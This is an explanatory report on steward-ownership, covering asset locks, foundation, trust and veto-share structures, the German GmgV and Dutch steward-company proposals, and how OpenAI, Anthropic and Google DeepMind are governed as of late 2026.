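# Steward-ownership and whether purpose-first company structures can hold in AI companies

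## What steward-ownership is and how it differs from other company forms

Under steward-ownership, the people who control a company, called stewards, cannot take its profits for themselves, and those profits serve the company's purpose. Stewards have the final say over the business, as ordinary owners do. They may draw a salary for work they do there, but they receive no dividends and cannot sell their position or leave it to their children. Outside investors can earn a return, provided their money does not buy them control. Writers on the subject usually cite Bosch, the German engineering group, and Patagonia, the American clothing company whose founder gave it away in 2022.

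Steward-ownership is an idea with no single legal form and, as Cools and Bueken stress in *Steward Ownership and Other Hybrid Group Structures*, no legal definition. Founders set it up using foundations, trusts or special classes of share, depending on what local law offers. Each approach separates the rights that an ordinary share combines, so this explanation begins with the ordinary share.

### What a share contains and what directors owe

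A share bundles voting rights with economic rights. Shareholders vote to elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. They also have a claim on dividends, a claim on whatever remains if the company closes and pays its debts, and the freedom to sell their shares at a gain. *Steward Ownership*, a handbook from the Purpose Foundation, the German organisation that promotes the idea, describes this bundling as a legal choice that people no longer notice because they are used to it. Its main effect is to make the company itself something people can buy. Whoever buys a majority of the shares gets both the power to run the business and the value it produces, usually at a price that only future profits can justify.

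Directors work for a company's shareholders, who own it. Under the doctrine of shareholder primacy, directors should run the company solely for the shareholders' financial benefit. The economist Milton Friedman gave the doctrine its best-known statement in 1970. Its legal force varies. Sanders and Neitzel (2025), in *Steward Ownership*, read the law of Delaware, the US state that matters most for listed companies, as obliging management to act solely in shareholders' interests, whereas German law contains no duty to maximise profit. Even where the law lets directors pursue other goals, shareholders who want higher returns can limit that freedom by electing a different board.

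Friedman's defenders hold that the state should deal with any harm companies do to outsiders, through taxes and fines, and that companies should pursue profit within those limits. Critics answer that companies operate across borders while states mostly regulate within them, that regulators know less about a business than its managers do, and that firms have a strong incentive to lobby against rules that would work. Steward-ownership came from the critics' side of this argument. Unlike most of their proposals, it changes who elects the directors and leaves the directors' duties as they are.

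In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann defined a nonprofit as an enterprise that may not distribute its earnings "to individuals who exercise control over it", such as members, officers, directors or trustees. It may earn as much as it likes, whereas in everyday speech a nonprofit is an organisation that makes no money. By Hansmann's definition, a car-parts maker that earns billions can be a nonprofit. A start-up whose founders hold ordinary shares is not one, even if it makes a loss. Sanders and Neitzel classify steward-owned businesses as nonprofits in Hansmann's sense.

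### The two principles

Two principles define steward-ownership, and most of its practical rules follow from them. The first, self-governance, keeps control with people who have a real connection to the business and its mission. The second makes profit a means to the company's purpose, so the company no longer exists to earn money for its owners.

Self-governance requires control to stay with people close to the business rather than absentee holders of capital, so Sanders and Neitzel want stewards who are active in the business as entrepreneurs. They also want stewards to be natural persons, because an anonymous investment company offers neither transparency nor personal commitment. They allow an exception for emergencies, such as the death of every steward in an accident, when a legal entity would have to step in, at least for a time. Control must not be for sale, because a buyer would need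 to recover the price, most obviously by getting round the ban on taking profits. Nor can it be inherited, since a steward's role is supposed to rest on personal commitment rather than kinship. The sitting stewards therefore choose their successors, looking for ability and agreement with the company's values.

The principle about profits requires an asset lock, a binding rule that neither profits nor liquidation proceeds may go to those who control the company. Stewards can receive market-rate pay for real work. The company reinvests the rest of its surplus, gives it away, or uses it to pay investors who hold no control. Sanders and Neitzel concede that the term "asset lock" is slightly misleading, because the company can still sell its assets. It can sell a factory, a patent or its whole operating business and start something else with the money, but the stewards cannot take the proceeds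 for themselves.

Sanders and Neitzel set out the resulting division of roles in a small table:

| | Steward | Investor |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the company and voting rights | Yes, for use as an engaged entrepreneur | No |
| Right to profits | No | Yes |

The two principles depend on each other. An asset lock deters people who want control in order to make money, so the stewards are more likely to be people who want to run the business. The ban on selling control protects the lock. If stewards could sell their votes at a price reflecting the company's value, they could cash in that value whatever the rules on dividends.

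Family firms have the most practical reason to accept such terms. In a 2023 German survey, about 42 per cent of family businesses had not yet found a successor within the family. A long-serving employee may be able to run the firm but unable to buy it. If the owner gives it away, the new owner can sell it to a competitor the following year. If the owner sells to a competitor or a fund, the buyer is likely to draw the purchase price back out of the company. An asset lock makes the gift safe because the successor can never turn control into cash. The successor gets the company without taking on debt, and the retiring owner can expect the next handover to work the same way.

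Founders often work for low wages in the hope of a lucrative sale later, and steward-ownership rules out that sale. The German draft law that Sanders and Neitzel helped to write would let a company make up the founders' missing wages as a deferred salary once it can afford to, but would give them no share of its market value. Critics in Germany called even the deferred salary hypocritical. That criticism seems weak, because back pay is limited to the wages a founder could have earned elsewhere, while a share of the company's value has no limit.

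A steward-owned company's purpose need not be noble. Cools and Bueken point out that it may be social, but may equally be to supply a good product or offer decent working conditions. It may also change. *Beyond Ownership As Usual*, by Manelli, Pek and colleagues, describes the purpose as a legally enshrined mandate that can last for generations, whereas Sanders and Neitzel say that each generation of stewards may redirect, sell or liquidate the business. Each description fits some real companies, because a company can have an asset lock, which stops its controllers from enriching themselves, without a purpose lock, which makes its stated purpose hard to change or ignore. To guard against mission drift, the gradual slide of its conduct from purpose towards profit, a company may want both.

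### Where the idea and the name come from

Steward-ownership is more than a century older than its name. The Purpose Foundation's timeline of steward-owned companies begins with a Hamburg savings bank in 1827 and lists Carl Zeiss under 1891 and Bosch under 1964. Zeiss, a German optics firm that the physicist Ernst Abbe brought under a foundation, is usually cited as the ancestor. The founders of these companies mostly reached similar arrangements independently, under different laws and for different reasons, which the Purpose Foundation compares to convergent evolution. So for most of the older companies, "steward-owned" is a label that later admirers applied.

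The Purpose Foundation says it coined the term "steward-ownership" in 2015, the year it was founded, and it published the first edition of its handbook in 2018. Sanders and Neitzel credit a slightly wider circle of German and Swiss entrepreneurs' groups with first treating the scattered examples as one concept. The German word is *Verantwortungseigentum*, which its inventors meant as ownership defined by responsibility for the thing owned, but many people hear it as "responsible ownership", which is much vaguer. The English term can be confused with "investor stewardship", which is what large asset managers call monitoring the companies in their portfolios and voting their shares. Those managers hold ordinary shares on behalf of clients who want a return.

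Much of the literature comes from people who want the model to spread. The Purpose Foundation belongs to a network that also invests in steward-owned companies, and Cools and Bueken observe that all three of the foundation's founders are involved in its funds. Sanders sits on the advisory board of a German association that campaigns for the model. These ties don't make their definitions wrong, but they are a reason to listen to sceptics as well. Cools and Bueken mainly warn that groups combining a company with a nonprofit have long served other purposes, including saving tax, shielding assets and entrenching the people already in charge. One therefore can't tell much from a foundation's presence at the top of a company without knowing what its rules allow.

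### How much profit a steward may take

Everyone in the field agrees that a steward should not be an ordinary shareholder, but they disagree about small stakes in the company, as two proposals for new company law show. In 2024 a German academic group that included Sanders and Neitzel published a full bill for a company with an asset lock. In January 2025 a Dutch working group sent the minister of justice nine pages of principles for a "steward company".

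The German bill separates votes from profits more strictly than the Dutch principles do. Under the bill, members of the company have votes but receive no profits. Managing directors receive no profits either, even if they are not members, because whoever runs the business from day to day holds much of the real power. Under the Dutch principles, shareholders receive profits but have no votes. A council of stewards holds the votes and receives no profits, and a statutory ceiling limits the stewards' pay. However, a footnote mentions existing Dutch companies, regarded as steward-owned in the Netherlands, in which some people have both profit rights and a limited number of votes, so that founders get a reward or family members keep an income. The principles also do not prohibit a managing director from holding profit-bearing shares, possibly all of them.

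Sanders and Neitzel see a threat to the concept when stewards have a profit interest. An enterprise with any such stewards falls outside Hansmann's definition, even if other stewards hold the majority. Stewards with profit rights can also protect investors' interests from a minority position. If a change to the charter needs three quarters of the votes, they can block it with just over a quarter. A director who owns profit-bearing shares also has a reason to lean towards profit in hundreds of daily decisions that the council never sees.

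One argument for the looser view is that it would attract businesses that the strict rule drives away. Another is that it matches the practice of the companies the movement holds up as models. Danish enterprise foundations, which have no owners and control a business company, allow executives of those companies to hold profit rights. Sanders and Neitzel acknowledge this, adding that such executives never hold all the profit rights and that a powerful public authority supervises the foundations. They set no exact limit on how much influence people with a profit interest may have, which they think depends on what steward-ownership is supposed to achieve.

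That seems right, and it has a consequence they do not discuss. When abandoning a company's purpose could make people a great deal of money, what a stake could become worth matters more than its size for holding the company to that purpose. One per cent of a mature brewery supplements a salary, but one per cent of a company that might grow a hundredfold could be worth more than everything else its holder will ever earn.

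Sources also disagree about how much investors without control may receive. Transformative Private Law, a legal blog, distinguishes a strict reading of the profit principle, which excludes all payouts to shareholders, from one that allows capped payouts as fair compensation for their investment. The Purpose Foundation accepts investors whose claims have a limit "in terms of time, amount or influence". The "or" appears to allow an investor an unlimited return as long as the investor has little influence. The Dutch principles also set no cap on what shareholders without votes may receive.

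### Neighbouring forms

Several better-known arrangements resemble steward-ownership, and companies often combine them with it, which adds to the confusion.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a US for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those affected by the company and a stated public benefit. The form changes what directors have to consider but not the basic rights attached to shares. Shareholders still elect the board, collect the profits and sell their shares to whomever they like. Manelli and colleagues find that the benefit corporation neither separates control from economic rights nor includes an asset lock. Patagonia was already a benefit corporation when its founder decided that the form was not enough for him.

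B Corp certification sounds like steward-ownership but is a private label, open to companies with any kind of ownership. A certifier scores a company's conduct in several categories and awards the label if the total is high enough. Renewal is voluntary, so new management can let the certification lapse without anyone's permission.

Charities have an asset lock, but they must also pursue a charitable purpose, and in return they usually receive favorable legal treatment. A steward-owned company, by contrast, can make window frames at a profit and spend the surplus on better machines. Sanders and Neitzel think such a company should receive no tax privileges and should compete like any other firm.

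Cooperatives are closer to steward-ownership, and some overlap with it. Members control a cooperative by democratic vote, and in many cooperatives they also receive part of the surplus, so the people in control take profits. Other cooperatives reinvest the whole surplus. An Italian rule that Manelli and colleagues cite requires a cooperative to place at least 30 per cent of its net earnings in reserves that members can never divide among themselves, even if they dissolve the cooperative. This is a partial asset lock. A cooperative that locked away all its earnings would be hard to distinguish from a steward-owned company with many stewards.

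Steward-ownership is defined by the rights owners have, while employee ownership only means that the owners are employees. An employee share plan that lets staff build up personal wealth is conventional ownership with a different set of owners. A trust that holds the votes on behalf of staff, with little or no right to profits and no right to sell, can qualify as steward-ownership.

Steward-ownership is hardest to distinguish from the founder-controlled company with dual-class shares, in which the founders keep shares that carry many votes each and sell shares with few or no votes to the public. According to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 41 per cent of US stock market flotations in 2025 involved more than one class of share, against about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. In an interview in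 the Purpose Foundation's handbook, the Oxford economist Colin Mayer calls steward-ownership in essence a form of dual-class shares, and gives Google's parent company, Alphabet, as a successful example of the type.

Mayer is right that steward-ownership and founder shares with extra votes both separate votes from money, but they do so to very different degrees. A founder with extra votes normally still owns a large block of stock, grows richer as the price rises, and may sell or bequeath the stake on whatever terms the charter allows. Institutional investors complain that controlling shareholders' interests may diverge from the financial interests of everyone else, and Mayer replies that a company should answer to more than its investors. That reply works as a defence of stewards, but it works for founders only as long as they happen to want what the company says it is for.

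### Four questions for any company

The Purpose Foundation declines to offer a mechanical definition and judges each company individually, on its attitude as well as its paperwork. Attitudes are difficult to inspect from outside. Four questions about the rules cover most of the ground:

1. Who controls the company?
2. Can control be sold or inherited?
3. Who gets the profits?
4. Who can undo the rules?

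People tend to forget the last question. A company can answer the other three satisfactorily and still amend its charter later, if those who would benefit have the votes. The Purpose Foundation doubts one of its own models for this reason. In what it calls the guardian model, a guardian holds the veto over such changes, instead of a foundation set up for the task. The guardian may be a single trusted individual. This arrangement is not always legally binding, so some people do not count it as steward-ownership.

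Carl Zeiss clearly qualifies as steward-owned. The Carl Zeiss Foundation owns all the shares of two companies, the optics maker Carl Zeiss AG and the glass maker Schott AG. A council within the foundation votes at their shareholder meetings, while a separate board looks after the foundation's purposes and funds. Cools and Bueken report that the charter forbids the foundation to sell the shares, bring in third parties or give up exclusive control unless a company's survival is under threat, in which case it may sell shares in that company or admit new capital. The charter also sets a minimum and a maximum for the profits that go to the foundation, which must spend them on keeping the companies going and on general economic, scientific and charitable causes. The foundation has no owners who could vote to undo these rules, and the state supervises it. The emergency exception is the one weakness,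 since somebody has to decide what counts as a threat to survival.

Sharetribe, a Finnish software company that converted in 2018, is a borderline case. Active stewards hold the voting shares, which carry no economic rights. A foundation holds a veto share, which has little or no economic value but lets its owner block fundamental changes to the company's governance or ownership. Sharetribe therefore does well on control and on protecting its rules from being undone, but the question about profits is harder. Manelli and colleagues describe how the conversion split each original share into one steward share and nine founder shares, which carry a claim on profits but no votes. A founder who stayed on as a steward could therefore have both control and an economic interest, a combination that Hansmann's definition excludes.

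Two features soften this. Sharetribe uses its annual profits to gradually buy back investors' shares at a price fixed in advance, and the founders receive their own returns only after the investors have been bought out. On the strict German reading, Sharetribe doesn't count as steward-owned until the founders' claims are gone. On the Dutch reading it might count now, and the Purpose Foundation lists it as an example without reservation. Calling a company steward-owned is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which reading they mean.

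### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in December 2026

Writers on steward-ownership have already classified some AI companies as steward-owned, but these classifications may be wrong. The Purpose Foundation's timeline includes OpenAI's former for-profit arm, and Manelli and colleagues name Anthropic as an example.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled and which capped investors' returns. Transformative Private Law, discussing the board's brief dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, judged that this structure "more or less" followed the two principles. The structure changed on 28 October 2025, when, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit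 became a PBC called OpenAI Group. All its shareholders own ordinary stock that rises with the company's value. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group and can replace its members at any time. When the change took effect, the foundation held 26 per cent of the stock, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, is also a PBC. Its unusual feature is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees whom Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as insulated from financial interest in the company. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the seven directors, while the seven co-founders hold a narrow majority of the general shareholder vote, which lets them choose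 the other three. The trustees look much like stewards, but the founders do not, since by Lichtenberg's account each also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, although each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity.

Google DeepMind is the simplest of the three because it is not a separately owned company. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014 and merged it with its own AI research group in 2023. Alphabet, a listed company with dual-class shares, controls it, and Alphabet's founders hold both votes and stock.

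## The legal forms that make it binding

Under ordinary company law, a founder's promise that nobody will ever take out the profits lasts only until a later majority of shareholders removes it from the charter. To make it last longer, founders have to give someone outside that majority a veto over the change, or transfer the shares to an owner that has no shareholders of its own. Founders can do this under existing law with foundations, trusts or veto shares. Germany and the Netherlands also have proposals for company forms designed for steward-ownership.

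Shareholders in an ordinary company monitor its managers because their own money is at stake. Steward-ownership deliberately removes that incentive, but stewards need monitoring too. If they award themselves a lavish consulting contract, there may be nobody with both the motive and the power to object. Sanders and Neitzel trace the problem to foundation law, where German scholars call it the "control gap".

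### One foundation on top

The Carl Zeiss Foundation is the sole shareholder of its two companies, so it holds every vote and receives every dividend. In Germany, the purpose a founder sets for a foundation binds later boards more or less permanently, and the law forbids converting the foundation into another kind of entity. Dutch law allows such a conversion if a court approves.

A foundation can share ownership of a company and still keep control. The founder's foundation holds 86 per cent of Pierre Fabre, a French maker of medicines and cosmetics, through a wholly owned holding company. Employees own 9.5 per cent, and the company itself owns the remaining 4.5 per cent. Cools and Bueken also describe a technique, available only in some countries, for bringing in investors without giving them a vote. The foundation keeps the shares and their votes, issues depositary receipts against the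 shares, and passes an agreed part of the dividends to the receipt holders.

The form creates a tension because one foundation must decide both how to run the company and how much of its profit to give away. *Status of Steward-Ownership Worldwide*, a country guide from the movement's national groups, warns that a board preoccupied with donating money may become a poor owner. Zeiss's separate council and board are one way to address this.

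Supervision of foundations varies by country. In Denmark, a public authority must approve changes to a foundation's charter and other fundamental decisions. German authorities have a similar role but, according to Sanders and Neitzel, often lack the staff and business knowledge to carry it out. The Netherlands has no such agency, but an interested party or the public prosecutor can ask a court to remove a board member, and Dutch courts have removed some who used a foundation's assets for private gain. An identical charter therefore gives more protection in Denmark than in Germany. This matters for the next section because the best evidence on how foundation-owned companies perform comes from Denmark.

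### Bosch's separate owners for votes and capital

Bosch puts the votes and the money in different organisations. Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity, owns 93.99 per cent of the company's capital but has no votes. ERBO II, a non-profit set up by the founder's descendants, owns 5.36 per cent, and the company holds 0.64 per cent of its own shares. Two partnerships, Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand and Robert Bosch Familientreuhand, own 0.01 and 0.001 per cent and together hold all the votes.

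The people who decide whether to build a factory would therefore gain almost nothing if the money were paid out as a dividend instead. The charity would gain, but it cannot vote for a larger dividend, so it depends on the voters' goodwill. Cools and Bueken note that some companies of this type guarantee the charity a minimum payment. Bosch gives its charity a preferential right to dividends.

The partners in the two voting entities could amend the company's charter, but to enrich themselves they would also need the charity to give up its 93.99 per cent stake. German tax law indirectly makes that very hard, because a charity that hands its assets to private individuals loses its tax exemption. No public authority supervises the partners. Despite its name, Robert Bosch Stiftung is legally a limited company, so the state's foundation supervisors have no jurisdiction over it either. The separation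 has lasted since 1964 in good part because the partners wanted to keep it.

### The veto share

Small companies can rarely afford their own foundation, so the Purpose Foundation devised the veto share, a cheaper arrangement in which stewards keep nearly all the votes and an outside foundation holds the veto.

Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, adopted steward-ownership in 2018. Its A-shares carry 99 per cent of the votes and no right to dividends. The founder and a co-owner hold them and may sell them only to Ecosia's employees or managers. The Purpose Foundation holds the B-shares, which carry 1 per cent of the votes, a capped dividend and a veto over any charter amendment that conflicts with steward-ownership. The A-shareholders therefore control the business but need the foundation's consent to turn their votes into money.

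The Finnish company Sharetribe has separate steward, founder, veto and investor shares. It gave the veto to a German entity, an arrangement that *Status of Steward-Ownership Worldwide* calls a cross-jurisdiction "legal hack". Companies and their lawyers often have to improvise like this because of national law. Austrian law appears to forbid separating votes from dividends, so lawyers there have proposed giving stewards 99 per cent of the votes, which leaves other shareholders with too few to have any power. Nobody had tried this when the guide's Austrian chapter was written. Dutch law is more accommodating. At least four foundations in the Netherlands offer to hold veto shares as a service, and stewards transfer their shares at face value, for instance one euro.

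How well a veto protects a company's purpose depends on which decisions it covers. Tony's Chocolonely, the Dutch chocolate maker, created a foundation and issued it a veto share that protects the company's mission statement. The company's supervisory board picked the foundation's first "mission guardians", who now choose their own successors. We Are Stewards, a Dutch group that promotes steward-ownership, objects that the foundation cannot stop a sale of the company or a change to its corporate structure, and that the other shareholders keep unlimited rights to profit. Ecosia's veto share protects the company's ownership arrangement as well as its mission.

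Even a well-drafted veto has two limits. It applies to formal changes, so it does little to stop inflated salaries or generous leases that don't require a charter amendment. It also depends on the holder, since the stewards and the veto foundation could agree to abolish the arrangement. The Purpose Foundation is not a wholly disinterested holder because it has links to investment funds.

### Why American founders turn to trusts

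US tax law makes it hard for an American founder to copy Zeiss. Since 1969, it has penalised private foundations, the usual vehicle for a wealthy family's giving, for owning too much of a business. A foundation and the people closely connected with it, such as its main donors and their relatives, may together hold no more than 20 per cent of a company's voting stock, or 35 per cent if unconnected people control the company. A foundation that receives more as a gift generally has five years to sell the excess. After that it owes a tax of 10 per cent of the excess holding's value, and a further 200 per cent if it still does not sell. Congress wanted to stop families from using tax-exempt foundations to keep control of their companies, but the rule also applies to founders who want to give up their wealth.

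In 2018 Congress added an exception meant for Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. The foundation must own all the voting stock and must not have bought it. Apart from a reasonable reserve, the company must pass all its net operating income to the foundation each year, and the donor's family may not work in the business or sit on its board. These conditions make the exception a poor fit for a company that plans to reinvest most of its profit, or for a founder who wants to stay on as a steward.

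A non-charitable trust is not subject to these limits because it claims no charitable status. The founder gets no income tax deduction for the gift and may owe gift tax on it, but gains freedom over how the company uses its money and who runs it.

### Perpetual purpose trusts

A perpetual purpose trust holds shares for a stated purpose and has no beneficiaries, so it has nobody who would profit from a sale of the company. In an employee ownership trust, by contrast, trustees hold the shares for the benefit of staff. Because they must act in the staff's interest, a high enough bid may make selling the company the right decision.

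Traditional trust law discourages trusts for non-charitable purposes and limits how long they can last. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many US states have adopted, allows them but usually limits them to 21 years. Delaware removed the limit, so a trust there can hold a company indefinitely. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is also a Delaware purpose trust, but it elects directors without owning the company.

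In 2018, Organically Grown Company, a produce distributor in Oregon, became the first US business to use the form for steward-ownership. Its staff and growers owned it, and many were about to retire, so the company faced rising costs to buy back their shares at a time when its competitors were merging. It bought out all the existing shareholders and began transferring ownership to a trust. Van Brakel (2019), writing in the Purpose Foundation's *Steward-ownership* booklet, says his organisation, the lender RSF Social Finance, provided a $10 million loan for the buyout and $1 million in working capital. Other investors were to buy non-voting stock that paid dividends. The company will not have to fund another buyout when later stewards retire, because the trust will own it.

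Patagonia's owners gave their company away in 2022 and needed no buyout. They first divided the stock into two classes:

| Holder | Share of all stock | Share of votes | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patagonia Perpetual Purpose Trust | 2% | 100% | Chooses the board and protects the company's values and independence |
| Holdfast Collective, a non-profit | 98% | 0% | Receives dividends and spends them on the environment |

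Suppose Patagonia earned $150 million in a year, and the board that the trust elected kept $50 million for the business and paid out the rest. Cools and Bueken describe the trust's shares as carrying votes but no economic rights, so Holdfast would receive the whole $100 million but would have had no vote on the amount.

Holdfast is a section 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of non-profit that is not subject to the limit on business holdings and can spend freely on lobbying. Gifts to it are exempt from gift tax, but donors get no income tax deduction. The 2 per cent given to the trust had no such exemption, and the *New York Times* reported that the Chouinard family would pay about $17.5 million in tax on it.

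The trust must approve changes to Patagonia's charter, so the trust's leaders control the rules. Patagonia said in 2022 that the Chouinard family would elect and oversee those leaders. The family can no longer take the money, but for now it still chooses who interprets the purpose it set, so the safeguard is weaker than the percentages suggest.

Ordinary trust law relies on beneficiaries to sue a trustee who misbehaves, but a purpose trust has no beneficiaries. In 2019, Oregon tried to improve oversight with a statute creating the stewardship trust, which has three roles. A trustee holds the company's voting shares, an enforcer supervises the trustee in place of beneficiaries, and a separate committee handles day-to-day administration. Sanders and Neitzel count the trustee and the committee members as the stewards because they ultimately control the company.

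A trust with an enforcer is an improvement on one that nobody can sue, but enforcers are private individuals who hold office under the trust's own terms, and no public authority checks that they are paying attention. If the founder names a friend, the supervision is likely to be lenient.

### The German draft of 2024

Sanders, Neitzel and four colleagues drafted the 2024 bill for a *Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (GmgV), a company with locked assets, at the request of three members of the German parliament. Two earlier drafts, from 2020 and 2021, would have added a variant to the GmbH, the ordinary German limited company. This one would create a separate form, partly because of EU law. A European directive requires member states to let companies with share capital convert into foreign legal forms, so a GmbH could escape its asset lock by moving abroad. The drafters argue that the directive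 does not apply to a company without shares.

The GmgV has members, like a cooperative or a club. People join with the consent of the existing members, and their membership ends when they leave or die, so there is nothing to sell or inherit. Only natural persons and entities that have their own asset lock may join. Each member has one vote unless the charter sets a different rule, and each contributes at least €5,000.

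Members and managing directors of a GmgV may draw market-rate pay but no profits. Investors can receive a limited share of profits under a contract, provided they have no vote and no close ties to a member. If the company closes, members get back what they put in, and the surplus goes to another GmgV or a charitable foundation. If the members sell the business, even to a competitor, the buyer gets an ordinary company, and the asset lock applies only to the purchase price.

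The drafters considered making every GmgV appoint a supervisory board and decided against it. Small firms would struggle with the cost, and might fill the seats with friends and relatives. They chose a chain of cheaper checks instead:

1. The managing director records every transaction with members and people close to them, and reports each year on compliance with the lock.
2. An auditor, or a tax adviser in small companies, examines the report, and the company publishes the result in the commercial register.
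3. A supervisory association, which every GmgV must join and help to pay for, investigates if something looks wrong. Employees can report breaches to it with legal protection.
4. The association can call a members' meeting, sue on the company's behalf or go to court to have the company dissolved.

A member who has taken a hidden profit, such as an inflated salary, must repay it. Deliberate breaches of the reporting duty are punishable offences. This is the only arrangement in this section designed mainly to address stewards who quietly take money without changing any rule. It is untried, and Sanders and Neitzel say it remains to be seen whether it will work.

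A GmgV could never convert into a German form without a lock. It could move abroad only by converting into an equivalent form, and the drafters give the example of a Swedish type of company that restricts dividends. The justice ministry at the time wanted to permit unrestricted moves within the EU to avoid a conflict with European law. Sanders and Neitzel reply that members could then convert their company into a form such as a French stock corporation and sell it for their own profit, which would make the lock worthless.

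### The Dutch principles of January 2025

The Dutch working group proposed a *rentmeestervennootschap*, or steward company, based on the ordinary private company (BV) but with the votes moved from the shareholders to a council of stewards. The council would appoint and dismiss the directors, amend the charter and decide on dividends, and its members would choose their own successors. The form has the advantage of being familiar to investors, who would still own shares and attend an annual meeting, though without a vote.

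The two proposals differ most in supervision. The Dutch principles include no compulsory audit of the separation between votes and profits, and no outside association. They borrow from foundation law, under which an interested party or the public prosecutor can ask a court to remove a steward. This costs little while nothing goes wrong, but it depends on someone noticing misconduct and taking it to court. The principles also allow a council of one, so a single person could be the only steward and the only managing director, with nobody inside the company to object.

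The Dutch asset lock is also easier to exit, because a steward company could convert into another legal form if a court agreed that the wealth it had built up would stay protected. The German drafters considered the same solution but rejected it because a court would have to work out, perhaps decades later, which assets the company had accumulated while the lock applied. They add that Dutch experience might change their minds.

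### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

Neither form is available yet. The German coalition that backed the project collapsed in November 2024, but the conservatives and Social Democrats, who formed the next government in 2025, included an "unalterable" asset lock in their coalition agreement. On 4 March 2026 the justice and finance ministries published a six-page outline, the BMJV's *Rahmenkonzept für eine Gesellschaft mit gebundenem Vermögen* (2026). In July the Greens, now in opposition, asked parliament to demand a bill as soon as possible. In early November the trade press still described the form as something the government "plans", as in VerkehrsRundschau's *Neue Rechtsform für Unternehmen sorgt für Kritik*.

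The Dutch project was further behind when Sanders and Neitzel reviewed it in March 2025, with principles but no statutory text. It is unclear whether the Dutch government has advanced it since then.

The German ministries' outline is stricter than the academic draft. It would put every GmgV under the existing auditing system for cooperatives, with a check at founding and audits every year or two. Companies with more than 20 members would need a supervisory board. When a GmgV closed, its surplus assets would go to another GmgV or to the state. Founders might also be able to make further clauses unalterable, such as those on the company's field of business or whether it can be sold. This would add a purpose lock, which the academic draft deliberately leaves out, to the asset lock.

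The most contested change is the ministries' proposal to make the lock "absolute", so that nobody, including investors without votes, could receive a return that depends on profits. Directors' bonuses tied to results would also be illegal. A GmgV would have few ways to raise outside money except borrowing at ordinary fixed interest.

The movement that campaigned for the law objects strongly. Stiftung Verantwortungseigentum's *Stellungnahme zum Rahmenkonzept des BMJV* (2026) warns that the ban would make the form practically unusable for many companies, because a start-up without profits cannot pay fixed interest and a firm in crisis will not find a lender willing to accept it. The group argues that fixed repayments can create more short-term pressure than a share of profits, and proposes limiting investors' returns by time or amount. The Greens' motion, *Neue Rechtsform „Gesellschaft mit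 gebundenem Vermögen“ praxistauglich gestalten und zügig einführen* (Beck, Tesfaiesus and colleagues, 2026), takes the same side and would also allow performance-related pay.

The ministries have a point about influence. Sanders and Neitzel concede that investors without votes can have considerable power in practice, since a company that needs another round of funding has to please them. But a ban solves this by shutting out every company that needs risk capital. A window-frame maker with steady earnings could use the ministries' version, but an AI developer that has to raise billions before it makes a profit could not.

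### The case against a new form

German company lawyers were hostile from the start. The commercial law scholar Mathias Habersack called the first draft a *Fremdkörper*, a foreign body, in the law of corporations. German doctrine assumes that members or shareholders decide a company's fate because they bear the financial consequences, and a company whose members can never benefit from its wealth breaks that link. The drafters responded mainly by leaving the GmbH unchanged and writing a separate statute. They also point out that foundations have always had asset locks, and that even a GmbH may not pay out its minimum capital. The new statute resolves most of the doctrinal objection, but it does not show that the link between control and financial consequences is unimportant.

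Critics object that GmgV members may not try very hard to run the company well because they cannot profit from it. Sanders and Neitzel answer that judges, academics and artists work hard without a share of profits, that the lock attracts people who want to run a business for its own sake, and that Danish foundations have managed large companies successfully. This answer is persuasive about the motivation of people who chose the role, but weaker on bad judgement, because a diligent steward with a mistaken strategy faces no shareholder revolt or takeover. The members' stake of €5,000 is too small to make up for that in a sizeable company.

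The German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) raises a related worry about efficiency. Its *Bedenken und Forderungen zum Rahmenkonzept* (2026) lists harder financing, poor allocation of capital across the economy, obstacles to a company finding its "best owner", and the dangers of a permanent lock. The best-owner argument only partly applies to the academic draft, since members can sell the business to whoever would run it best, but they have no personal reason to do so. The objection becomes much stronger if the ministries let founders permanently forbid a sale.

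The most heated dispute is over tax. Heirs to an ordinary German company may owe inheritance tax when they receive the shares. A GmgV has no shares to inherit, so control of a large fortune could pass from one generation of members to the next untaxed. *Etikettenschwindel, Steuervermeidung, Bürokratieaufbau, Erstarrung* (2026), a press release from the pro-market think tank Stiftung Marktwirtschaft, calls the form mislabelled and a means of avoiding tax. The think tank's chairman, Michael Eilfort, considers the form completely superfluous. In a longer paper, *"Verantwortungseigentum" als Rechtsform für Unternehmen*, he argues that a few people would benefit, above all if the form escaped inheritance and gift tax entirely.

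The ministries' outline partly accommodates his view by proposing that each GmgV pay a periodic substitute for inheritance tax, modelled on the levy that German family foundations pay every 30 years. Stiftung Verantwortungseigentum replies that family foundations pay the levy because they can enrich a family, whereas nobody in a GmgV receives more than a refund of the original contribution. It considers the proposed tax a wealth tax on a single legal form and a breach of the coalition's promise neither to favour nor to penalise the GmgV.

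Supporters have the better argument on inheritance tax, as long as the asset lock holds. The tax falls on people who become richer, and successors who can draw only a market salary don't become richer. But if owners take out profits disguised as salaries or contract payments, the critics are right and the company becomes a way to keep family wealth untaxed. The case for not taxing successors therefore depends on audits that can catch these payments.

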